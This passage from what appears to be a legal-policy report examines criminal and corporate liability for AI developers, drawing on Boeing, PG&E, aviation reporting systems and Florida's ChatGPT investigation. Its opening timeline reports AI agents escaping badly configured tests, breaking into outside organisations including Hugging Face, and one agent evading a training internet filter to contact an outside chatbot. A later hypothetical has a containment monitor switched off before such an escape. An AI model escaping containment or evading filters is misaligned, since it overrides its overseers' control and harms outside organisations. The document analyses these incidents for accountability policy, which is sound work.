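| From April | Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
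| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed its three incidents |
| August | OpenAI and METR published their reports on Hugging Face |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot |

OpenAI could not have learned from Anthropic's incidents before July, because Anthropic had not yet disclosed them. Prosecutors would instead need evidence that OpenAI's staff had seen similar behaviour in their own agents. By September, however, any manager running such tests at a frontier developer would have struggled to claim that they had never thought of the danger. This matters for negligence and also for recklessness, which requires actual awareness of the risk.

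Defence lawyers would argue that the September incident, in which an agent evaded a filter and consulted a chatbot, was very different from hundreds of agents attacking a company. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require anyone to have predicted the exact sequence of events. It would probably be enough that a developer could foresee its agents getting out of a test and interfering with someone else's computers.

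A company's response to earlier incidents also counts. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and stopped the affected training run in September. If it strengthened its containment during those pauses and a new kind of escape still happened, its managers would look much more careful than PG&E's did after the tower collapse. If it instead restarted the same tests with the same safeguards, prosecutors would use the earlier reports as leading evidence at a trial.

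### Florida's theory: the chatbot as accomplice

Florida is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over whether ChatGPT helped a man accused of murder. The investigation does not depend on an AI agent acting by itself.

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and shot six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors reviewed the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reports that in the hours and minutes before the attack he asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters, and how many victims it takes to get media attention. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened the investigation to include the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the main suspect had also used ChatGPT.

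Uthmeier wants to know how much OpenAI's executives knew and what they intended when they designed the product. He has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and called for a new criminal statute.

A chatbot can say things that would make a human an accomplice. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal palace in December 2021. Chail had told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen, and it had called the idea "very wise". The sentencing judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. Krook thinks a person who said the same would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since in English law a few encouraging words can be enough.

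Prosecutors would struggle to identify a human with the necessary intention. Under Florida law, an accomplice must intend the crime to happen and do or say something to help it along. OpenAI's staff presumably did not know who the suspect was. Florida would have to show that they deliberately contributed to this shooting by building a product that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people.

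Two recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that it would probably fail. Both were civil cases, and neither binds a Florida court applying state criminal law, but the justices based their reasoning on the traditional criminal law of aiding and abetting.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money, and had not done enough to stop it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that an accomplice must consciously and culpably take part in the wrongdoing. In its view, providing a service to everyone on the same terms and failing to remove some bad users fell well short of that. It also saw no general duty to cut those users off.

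In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers who sold weapons to traffickers for its drug cartels. The Court, again unanimous, rejected the claim. Mexico argued that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law and kept supplying them, but it had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. Knowing that some customers will misuse a product, and not caring enough to stop them, does not normally make the seller an accomplice.

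OpenAI's position looks similar. Its executives surely know that some users are planning crimes, just as gun makers know that some guns will reach criminals. Uthmeier's complaint that OpenAI should have alerted the police also concerns a failure to act, which rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the law already imposes a duty.

He has one good way to distinguish these cases. Twitter mostly displayed what its users wrote, and the gun makers sold identical products to dealers, while ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user and can respond directly to a stated plan. If a user says he intends to shoot people and the model helps him choose a time and place, that looks much more like help with a particular crime. But it still doesn't show which person at OpenAI intended to give that help.

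The evidence was stronger in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiring with a small-town doctor. The company had sold him far more morphine than any ordinary practice could need, and had encouraged him to buy in bulk. An AI developer might be convicted on similar grounds if its staff knew that a customer was running a fraud, kept the account open because it was profitable, and helped make the fraud more effective.

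Florida could also drop the accomplice theory and allege manslaughter through gross carelessness, which would not require prosecutors to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students at his school. They had bought him the gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them his violent drawing, but they did not take him home. Although he killed deliberately, his parents were still liable because they had specific reasons to foresee what he might do.

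Knowing in general that some chatbot users are dangerous would not be comparable to that drawing. The case would be closer if an employee had read the suspect's messages and decided to do nothing, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the employee had a duty to intervene and that a refusal or a call to the police would have prevented the deaths. A refusal might not have, because anyone can find out when a campus is busy by visiting it.

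### Finding a guilty mind in a company's systems

An obstacle in both OpenAI cases is that no individual seems to have had a guilty mind. Some lawyers think courts should look for a guilty mind in the way the company works.

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, calls her version of this idea "systems intentionality". She argues that a company shows what it intends through the systems it adopts and keeps using. If a bank's software charges fees to dead customers every month and the bank leaves it running, the bank means to charge them, even if no employee decided to. A one-off error, such as a clerk mistyping an account number, would not show intention.

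The Australian civil case *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024) shows how such evidence can be used. A college had two checks to catch students whom recruiters had signed up improperly. It removed both when enrolments fell, although it knew this would leave some people with government loans for courses they would never take. The High Court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct against the college.

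Suppose an AI developer's tests include a monitor that stops any agent trying to reach outside computers. The monitor slows the tests, so the company switches it off before a launch. Three teams take part in the decision, and none sees the whole risk. If an agent then escapes, a court following Bant's approach could infer that the company had accepted escapes in exchange for faster testing. The inference would be stronger if the company had kept the monitor off after an earlier escape.

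Australia's federal criminal code already lets prosecutors prove that a company authorised a crime by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that it failed to create a culture of compliance. Parliament passed Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 partly because of cases like the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Under the Act, an organisation can be convicted if the way it was run caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and jurors may consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged the failure. But senior managers must have played a substantial part in the failure, and most of the companies convicted have been fairly small ones, whose managers are easy to link to the work.

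Critics reasonably object that after an accident, almost any system can look as if somebody designed it to fail. PG&E's orphaned hooks might show that the company had accepted the risk of fire, or only that it was badly organised, and recklessness should mean more than bad organisation. Evidence of what the company did after a clear warning helps to distinguish the two, but there will be no such evidence for an entirely new kind of accident.

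"Safety culture" is also a vague basis for a criminal charge. Jurors might see one engineer's angry message beside a hundred pages of sensible policy and have to decide which represented the company. Developers would respond by writing better manuals, whether or not anyone followed them. Australian prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, perhaps because it is easier to prove what one person did than what an organisation was like. In AI cases, prosecutors would have a stronger case if they relied on facts they can date, such as when the company removed a safeguard, who received the earlier incident report and how long the agents ran after the first alert.

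AI agents also raise the question of whether their aims should count as the company's own. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies increasingly think through their algorithms, so the law should sometimes treat what an algorithm does as part of the corporate mind. This makes sense when a company uses a pricing program to fix prices with its competitors, but much less sense for the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents were escaping OpenAI's control and damaging its interests. A court could more fairly judge OpenAI on the containment it chose than on the goals of the agents that got past it.

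Even if courts accepted all of this, they could use it to convict only the company. To imprison an executive for the switched-off monitor, prosecutors would need a separate offence that requires its own proof of a state of mind, such as recklessness in approving the change. South Korea's workplace-death law takes this approach by making executives personally responsible for setting up safety systems. An AI law could require a named manager to approve in writing any decision to weaken containment, so that prosecutors investigating an escape could examine a specific manager's decision.

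## Penalties that fall on the company

If prosecutors cannot prove that any one person had a guilty mind, they may still be able to punish the company. A court can fine it, order it to compensate victims or put it on probation, and a regulator can suspend its licence. Large companies usually negotiate a deal before a trial. In a **deferred prosecution agreement**, prosecutors file charges against a company and drop them if it pays and reforms. In a **non-prosecution agreement**, they promise on similar terms not to file charges. Either deal may require a **monitor**, an outsider who spends a few years checking whether the company has changed.

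Boeing signed one agreement of each kind, and a plea deal in between, over two crashes that killed 346 people.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in Indonesia in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. Both had an automated flight-control system called MCAS. Boeing later admitted that its employees had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about how MCAS worked. The FAA had therefore relied on incomplete and inaccurate information when it decided how much training pilots needed. As at Davis-Besse, prosecutors charged the deception rather than the harm, in this case as conspiracy to defraud the United States.

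| | January 2021 | July 2024 (rejected) | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of deal | Deferred prosecution | Guilty plea | Non-prosecution |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| For victims' families | $500 million | Judge to decide | A further $444.5 million |
| Other money | $1.77 billion for airlines | $455 million for compliance, quality and safety | $455 million for the same |
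| Oversight | No independent monitor | Monitor chosen by the government | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
| Length | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 2 years |

Most of the $2.5 billion in Boeing's first settlement was for airlines, and Boeing had already set that money aside. According to Creamer Media's *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement*, the criminal penalty equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding full flight-simulator training for 737 pilots. If Boeing had faced no other costs, that penalty would have left it no worse off than if it had told the truth.

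The Department of Justice did not require a monitor for Boeing in 2021. It blamed the deception on specific individuals and concluded that misconduct was not pervasive at the company, according to PubKGroup. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper programme to prevent fraud.

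Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) set the fine at $487.2 million, twice Boeing's gain, with credit for the half it had already paid. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. Fortune (2025) notes that he objected to a clause about considering race when choosing the monitor and to the court having no say in choosing or supervising that person, but not to the size of the fine. Todd Haugh, a business law professor cited by Legal Dive, thought the second objection was the important one, because a monitor whose advice Boeing ignored could not have turned to the judge.

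After President Trump took office, the U.S. Department of Justice stopped asking Boeing for a guilty plea. Under the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted the facts but avoided a conviction. Boeing could count money it had spent since July 2024 toward the $455 million. When the agreement ends, Boeing's chief executive must certify that the company met its obligations, and a knowingly false certificate could be a crime.

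### What the families objected to

Some of the families asked O'Connor to keep the case alive. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he listed six objections:

1. The agreement bypassed the judge's power to review the dismissal.
2. Prosecutors could not enforce it, because the time limit for charging Boeing had passed.
3. Boeing would have no independent monitor.
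4. The fine was not the highest possible.
5. By compensating victims, Boeing was in effect buying its way out of a conviction.
6. The government had no good reason to fear losing at trial.

O'Connor agreed with the third and sixth. A year earlier, the department had told him that Boeing could not fix its culture without a monitor, but now it trusted Boeing to hire its own consultant. He called the department's fear of an acquittal "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. The department had cited the acquittal of the one Boeing pilot it prosecuted, but the pilot's defence was that he was a scapegoat for the company.

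O'Connor still dismissed the case in November 2025. Under the case law, he could refuse only if the prosecutors had acted in bad faith, for instance by taking a bribe, or had failed in their duties to the victims, and not merely because he thought the deal was bad.

The families lost again on appeal in March 2026, in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges answered the second objection by saying that the charge was still pending when Boeing signed, so prosecutors could file it again if Boeing broke the agreement. They also said they had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called the families' challenge to the first deal premature in 2023 and now said it was too late. In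 May the court refused to rehear the case, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the ruling took effect on 18 June 2026.

Some families did not want a trial. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the 2025 deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The new fund alone gives each victim's estate about $1.3 million, and a trial would have delayed that money or put it at risk.

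English law gives judges more control over deferred prosecution agreements, which take effect only if a judge finds that they are in the interests of justice and that their terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. With that power, O'Connor would probably have refused the 2025 deal. But English prosecutors can offer these agreements only for listed economic crimes, so Parliament would have to add AI safety offences to the list.

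### Do monitors work?

Like Boeing, PG&E failed to reform, even though it had a monitor and Boeing did not. A judge appointed the monitor after PG&E's 2010 gas explosion, and the monitor was in place when the Camp Fire broke out. The monitor was at first assigned mainly to gas safety, but the fire started on an electricity line. When PG&E's probation ended in 2022, the judge wrote that the company had "gone on a crime spree" during it.

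Outsiders can rarely check a monitor's work. HSBC, a British bank, accepted a monitor in 2012 as part of a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. A judge ordered the release of one of the monitor's reports, but an appeals court overruled him in 2017, so the public still has little basis for judging whether the monitor achieved much. Prosecutors dropped the charges that December.

A monitor at an AI developer could be quite useful if the job were narrow. If a developer had settled a case over our engineer's skipped test, for example, a monitor with access to the computer logs could check every later release against the list of required tests. A monitor asked to fix the developer's "safety culture" would have a much harder job, and would probably have to rely on interviews with people who knew which answers were expected. The monitor should also be able to go to a judge if the company ignores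 the monitor's advice, a power that Boeing's plea deal did not include.

### Three industries compared

HSBC paid about $1.92 billion after letting Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its accounts and handling payments for countries under American sanctions. In the nuclear industry, FirstEnergy received a civil penalty over its Davis-Besse plant.

| Who paid | Penalty | Share of a year's revenue | Any individual convicted? |
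|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing (aviation) | $243.6 million in 2021, and the same again in 2025 | About 0.4% each time | No; one acquitted |
| HSBC (banking) | $1.92 billion in 2012 | About 2.8% | No |
| FirstEnergy (nuclear) | $5.45 million in 2005 | About 0.05% | Yes, two former employees |

The percentages are based on Boeing's revenue in the year before each deal, HSBC's revenue in 2012, and the revenue of FirstEnergy's parent company in 2005. FirstEnergy's nuclear company later paid another $28 million to avoid trial, bringing its total to about 0.3% of that revenue.

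Companies often pay penalties when none of their staff are punished. Brandon Garrett, an American law professor, studied about 300 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2014. In about two-thirds of them, prosecutors charged no individual. Prosecutors probably let some guilty people off in exchange for the company's money, and in other cases the wrongdoing was probably spread among too many people to convict any one of them.

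### What a fine means to an AI developer

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. The company has not confirmed this. At that rate it takes in about $192 million a day, or $133,000 a minute:

| Penalty | Amount | Time for OpenAI to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum per violation | $1 million | 7½ minutes |
| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
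| FirstEnergy's record nuclear penalty | $5.45 million | 41 minutes |
| Boeing's 2021 criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 30 hours |
| HSBC's settlement | $1.92 billion | 10 days |
| EU maximum for general-purpose models (3%) | $2.1 billion | 11 days |

The penalty of $3 million a day proposed in New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would cost OpenAI about 1.6% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. A company could easily decide to pay that while it argued with the regulator.

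Comparing fines with revenue makes them look a little smaller than they are, because revenue is not profit. A developer that spends nearly everything it earns on computing would find $2.1 billion painful. The smaller fines also matter more to smaller developers. A company at California's $500 million revenue threshold would take about 17 hours to earn $1 million. But a fixed maximum that is reasonable for the smallest company covered will be trivial for the largest, a problem that a maximum set as a percentage of revenue avoids.

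Under the rule that prosecutors used for Boeing, the maximum fine also depends on the case. For federal crimes, an American court can fine an offender up to twice what the offender gained or twice what others lost, whichever is greater. In 2024 the victims' families argued that Boeing's maximum fine was about $24.8 billion, based on twice the victims' losses. The Justice Department used Boeing's gain instead and arrived at $487.2 million.

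For our engineer's company, the gain would be what it earned by releasing the model early. If skipping the test let it launch two weeks sooner and make an extra $100 million in sales, the maximum fine would be twice that, $200 million. But the company would argue that customers chose the model for its quality and would have waited. A judge can also abandon the calculation if it would make sentencing too complicated, so an AI law should allow a fine based on a percentage of revenue as an alternative.

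### Who actually pays?

Shareholders usually pay first, because a fine reduces the value of their company. They may have had nothing to do with the violation, and some will have bought their shares after it happened. In an extreme case, PG&E compensated fire victims partly in shares, through a trust that came to own about a fifth of the company. Any later fine on PG&E would have fallen partly on those victims. A nonprofit foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so a fine on OpenAI would leave the foundation with less to give away.

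The company may also pass the penalty on to staff, through job cuts or smaller bonuses, and to customers, through higher prices. An AI developer with close competitors could not raise its prices much without losing business, but one whose customers had built their software around its model could raise them further.

The manager who ordered the violation may still profit from it. Suppose the head of model releases gets a $5 million bonus for launching by June and tells the engineer to skip the test. The regulator discovers this two years later and fines the company $1 million. By then the manager may have spent the bonus, sold their shares and moved to a competitor.

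Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. Nobody charged him with a crime. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a civil case over what he had told investors about the plane's safety, without admitting or denying the claims.

A legislature can reduce this problem without prison by making companies hold back part of a manager's pay. British rules require banks to do this with senior managers' bonuses, and to be able to reclaim the money for years afterwards if misconduct comes to light. A similar rule could make AI developers lock the shares they award for a launch until the regulator has reviewed it. This would work best on people who expect to become rich from those shares.

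Companies can also shift the cost of penalties to insurers. Boeing's 2025 agreement bars the company from accepting reimbursement for the penalty from anyone or claiming a tax deduction for it. An AI law should include both conditions.

Insurance is more useful for compensating victims. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that frontier developers are partly **judgment-proof**, meaning they are too poor, relative to the harm they could cause, for money penalties to deter them. He proposes requiring them to insure against catastrophic accidents, as nuclear operators must. Victims could then be paid even if the developer went bankrupt, and the developer would pay for some of its risk in advance. He also expects insurers to inspect developers, as nuclear insurers inspect power stations. But insurers have decades of experience with reactors and hardly any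 with frontier AI, so their first premiums would be little better than guesses.

### Losing permission to operate

The largest costs in the Boeing and FirstEnergy cases came from losing permission to operate. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months, and Creamer Media reports that Boeing expected more than $20 billion in costs related to the plane. FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor was shut down for two years, which cost the company roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity. In both cases the government's first penalty was about 1% of those costs. The companies would have had to pay some of these costs anyway, such as the reactor repairs, but a suspension is clearly more frightening than most fines.

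The same would be true in AI. If OpenAI had to withdraw all its models, it would lose about $192 million a day. Withdrawing only the newest would cost less, since many customers could go back to an older one. A regulator could also let the company keep its current products but restrict what it does next. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing because of its misconduct towards customers, and kept the limit in place until 2025. A regulator could similarly limit the size of an AI developer's training runs until it had fixed its testing. Customers would hardly notice, but the company would fall further behind its competitors every month.

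A company convicted of a crime can also lose its government contracts. This may have been the most serious threat to Boeing, one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers. Fortune (2025) reports that experts thought a conviction could jeopardise its status as a federal contractor. But governments find it hard to carry out this threat against a company they depend on, and they may come to depend on the leading AI developers too.

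### Arthur Andersen and the corporate death penalty

The **corporate death penalty** is the forced closure of a company as a punishment. Under American sentencing rules, if a company exists mainly to commit crimes, a court should set the fine high enough to take everything the company owns. This rule would cover a fake charity but not an ordinary AI developer that broke a safety rule. The Sanders-Casar bill would go much further by allowing the forced dissolution of companies that had otherwise operated legally.

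Prosecutors can also destroy a company without meaning to. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff. In March 2002 prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice because its employees had shredded documents about Enron. Many clients left before the trial started. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. By the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had about 200 employees left. The Court ruled that the judge had not made clear enough to the jury that a conviction required proof of conscious wrongdoing.

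After that, prosecutors became more wary of charging big companies. A 2016 report by Republican staff in Congress found that Justice Department leaders worried about the financial system and, partly for that reason, overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute HSBC.

The evidence suggests that Andersen's collapse was unusual. Gabriel Markoff, a legal researcher, found no publicly traded company that failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. Since then, several of the world's largest banks have pleaded guilty and stayed in business, as has PG&E, which pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. This evidence isn't conclusive, because prosecutors may have offered the companies most likely to collapse deals that avoided conviction, and regulators let the banks keep permissions they could have lost when they were convicted.

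Arthur Andersen's clients were paying for its reputation for honesty, and they could move to another auditor within months. An electricity company's customers mostly can't leave. An AI developer is somewhere in between. Many businesses could switch to a competitor's model in weeks, and might do so if they thought a court was about to shut down the one they used. But a conviction for skipping a safety test would not make the model worse at writing code, so many customers would probably stay.

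### What would happen to the model?

When a court closes a factory, it can sell the machines. An AI developer's main asset is its model weights, which anyone with access can copy. A court closing the company would have three main choices:

- **Delete them.** The Federal Trade Commission has made several companies delete algorithms built with data they had obtained improperly, including Everalbum, a photo app, in 2021. But deletion is irreversible. If an appeals court cleared the developer three years later, as happened to Andersen, nobody could give the model back. Prosecutors might also need it as evidence.
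- **Hand them to the government.** The forfeiture provisions in the Sanders-Casar bill could have this effect. The government would then own a model that it had called too dangerous for a private company, and would have to protect it from thieves and from its own officials.
- **Sell them.** This would raise money for victims and creditors, but the likeliest buyers are competitors. Andersen's closure left four big accounting firms instead of five, and a court that sold a frontier model to a rival would make an even smaller group smaller still.

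None of these would work for weights that the company had already published, since other people would have copies. The staff would also keep their knowledge, and many would soon do similar work for a competitor or in another country.

Customers would need time to replace the model. A hospital that uses it to check drug doses could not switch overnight without some risk to patients. The court could ban new training and appoint an administrator to keep existing services running for, say, six months. The administrator would also have to keep paying the people who protect the weights and watch for misuse, who might otherwise be the first to leave a company that is closing.

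Large American banks have to file plans for winding themselves up in a crisis, and owners of nuclear plants have to set money aside to dismantle them. An AI regulator could require each frontier developer to plan for its own closure, including who would take control of its weights, how customers would move to another service, and how it would shut down any AI agents still running. The developer could also put enough money in a separate fund to pay its security staff for a year. Without such a plan, closing a large developer might be so disruptive that no judge would order it, and its executives would know that.

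## Prosecution and honest reporting in aviation

A court can fine or close a company only after somebody finds out what went wrong, and the company's own staff usually know first. If they expect to be punished, they may keep quiet. This has been a bigger concern in aviation than in most industries, because aviation relies on staff to report small mistakes before the same mistakes kill people. The industry has responded with a principle called **just culture**, which protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment, but does not cover gross negligence or deliberate violations.

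The standard example is TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on its way into Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) notes that the crash led to the first American reporting system.

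### What Americans get for reporting

The FAA first ran that system itself, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took it over in 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Two other schemes cover mistakes that a company is likely to hear about anyway:

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation Safety Action Program | Voluntary disclosure |
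|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers | Staff of companies that have joined | The company |
| To whom | NASA | A committee from the company, the FAA and usually a union | The FAA |
| Protection | The FAA does not use the report for enforcement, and waives fines and licence suspensions for many honest mistakes | Neither the FAA nor the company punishes the reporter | The FAA normally imposes no fine |
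| What is left out | Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations | Crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety | Deliberate violations, and those the FAA has already found |

NASA removes the reporter's name before it shares a report, unless the report describes a crime or an accident. To avoid a fine or suspension, the reporter must file within ten days and must not have been found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can record the violation.

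Under similar rules, reporting the missed test the next morning would protect our engineer if they had forgotten it, but not if they had skipped it on purpose to meet a launch date. Many real cases would fall in between, such as when an engineer skips a required test because everyone on the team thinks it is obsolete.

Rules like these do not guarantee trust. In 2007 the FAA's deputy administrator said the agency had a very strong safety culture, but Paylor (2007) quotes an air traffic controllers' union official who said the agency practised "a blame and punishment culture". The FAA started a protected reporting scheme for its controllers the following year.

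### Keeping safety investigators away from blame

International rules also require any inquiry into blame to be separate from the safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets out these rules in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. Under them, investigators should keep witness statements and cockpit recordings confidential unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations.

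The separation between safety investigations and prosecutions is far from complete, because investigators publish their conclusions and prosecutors can read them. In March 2011 a controller at Zurich cleared two aircraft to take off on crossing runways. One braked in time and, according to Flying, nobody was hurt. A Swiss prosecutor used the investigators' public report to charge the controller, SKYbrary reports. A district court acquitted him in 2016, but a higher court found him negligent in 2018, and he appealed.

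EU Regulation 376/2014 goes further than Annex 13 by protecting the people who report. Pilots, controllers and other staff must report listed incidents within 72 hours. Employers may not punish them for honest mistakes, and governments should not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learned of only from a report. But the second protection is subject to national criminal law, so each country decides how far that protection limits its prosecutors.

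*Just culture*, by the Finnish regulator Traficom, quotes the regulation's definition of just culture, which covers actions "commensurate with" a person's experience and training. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, recommends a substitution test for applying this sort of standard. The test is whether someone with similar training, knowing only what the accused knew at the time, would have acted differently. If the answer is "probably not", blaming the individual will not help.

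The test would work well for an engineer who trusted a misleading dashboard, but less well where a whole profession has bad habits. If engineers at every developer routinely skip a check before launches, an engineer who does the same passes easily, and the regulator should look at the people who set the launch dates. The group quotes the psychologist Patrick Hudson's remark that "most violations are caused by a desire to please rather than willfulness".

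### What happened in Denmark

Danish incident reporting fell sharply and recovered within a few years. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what was in its incident reports. By 1998, according to Christensen, who worked for the regulator, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Publicity was enough to cause this fall, without any prosecution.

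In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members did not report. Parliament then unanimously passed a law, in force from August 2001, that made three changes at once:

- Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports had to report incidents, or face a fine.
- The authorities had to keep the reports confidential, and anyone who leaked a reporter's identity could be punished.
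- Reporters could not be prosecuted on the basis of their reports.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the limits of the immunity given to people who file safety reports. They have to file within 72 hours, and the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. Employers can still retrain them or move them to other work, but only for flight safety reasons.

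Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the new system's first year, up from 15 the year before. The earlier 15 were all losses of separation, meaning that two aircraft had come too close together, while the new system also covered many other events. Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50, according to GAIN Working Group E.

Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), an ICAO paper presented by Denmark. The increase lasted, with Denmark receiving 3,617 reports in 2002 and averaging about 3,700 a year until early 2007.

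Immunity does not fully explain Denmark's results. Parliament had also made it illegal not to report, and the air traffic service had briefed its controllers, hired six investigators and recording specialists, and started telling people what happened to their reports. Hudson's paper for the Dutch parliament, *Drawing the Line*, lists embarrassment and the belief that nothing will change among the reasons people don't report, and immunity removes neither. Denmark's experience is therefore evidence for the combined measures, but little evidence of what immunity would do alone.

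More reports also help only if someone acts on them. Denmark learned from its reports that private pilots were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and ran a safety campaign. According to Christensen, there were 52 of these incidents in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The total number of reports stayed steady, so the drop was probably not just due to pilots reporting less.

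### What happened in the Netherlands

The Dutch evidence is more directly about prosecution. On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility, controllers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 to take off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the same runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 and stopped, and nobody was hurt.

Investigators found many problems in the control tower. The buttons for a new set of runway lights were confusing, the assistant controller had no radar screen, and the person coaching the trainee was also supervising the whole tower. The air traffic service, LVNL, made 23 recommendations, all about the system.

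Prosecutors charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with controlling traffic dangerously. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) records that the first court acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

Controllers' incident reports fell by half during the proceedings. Moxon, in Flight International, quotes LVNL's head as saying "We are still suffering because of it". According to Brüggen and Smeitink (2014), reporting took about five years to recover. The penalty was trivial, so controllers were presumably frightened of being prosecuted at all.

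There are good reasons to be careful with this figure:

- **The numbers are small.** Brüggen and Smeitink's chart of incidents caused by air traffic control has a scale that stops at 45 a year, so a fall of half means a couple of dozen reports at most.
- **Actual incidents may have fallen too**, since LVNL was fixing the problems in its tower.
- **The figures come from LVNL**, which employed the defendants and wanted the law changed. Brüggen was its safety manager.

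However, Flight International reported that a safety official at Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, had seen no similar fall across Europe. He meant this as reassurance, but it also makes a Europe-wide cause less likely.

In *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009) asked pilots, controllers, police, judges and others about the link directly, through 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires. He concluded that harsher use of criminal law had made people less willing to report in some areas, but his study cannot measure the size of the effect. He knew both sides, having spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining LVNL.

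The Dutch compromise is more useful to anyone drafting an AI law. Since 2007, reporting has been compulsory, and prosecutors do not charge people over honest mistakes that prosecutors learn of only through a report. They can still prosecute gross negligence and intentional wrongdoing. Even then, they cannot use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, but they can use it against others.

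Members of parliament had feared that reporting would fall. According to *Implementatie van de EU richtlijn (2003/42/EG)* (Zethof, 2008), the Dutch inspectorate received 7,881 incident reports in the first year and referred none to prosecutors. The inspectorate had no earlier national total to compare with, but airlines and other organisations saw no drop in their internal reports, and one saw a clear rise. By 2024, according to LVNL (2024), there had been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years. Prosecutors and the industry meet four times a year to discuss where gross negligence begins.

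The experience of the two countries is fair evidence that people report less when they fear prosecution or publicity over honest mistakes. The figures don't show how much less AI engineers would report. The Dutch experience after 2007 suggests that staff can tolerate the threat of prosecution for gross negligence if they trust prosecutors not to apply the term too broadly.

### Aviation still prosecutes lies

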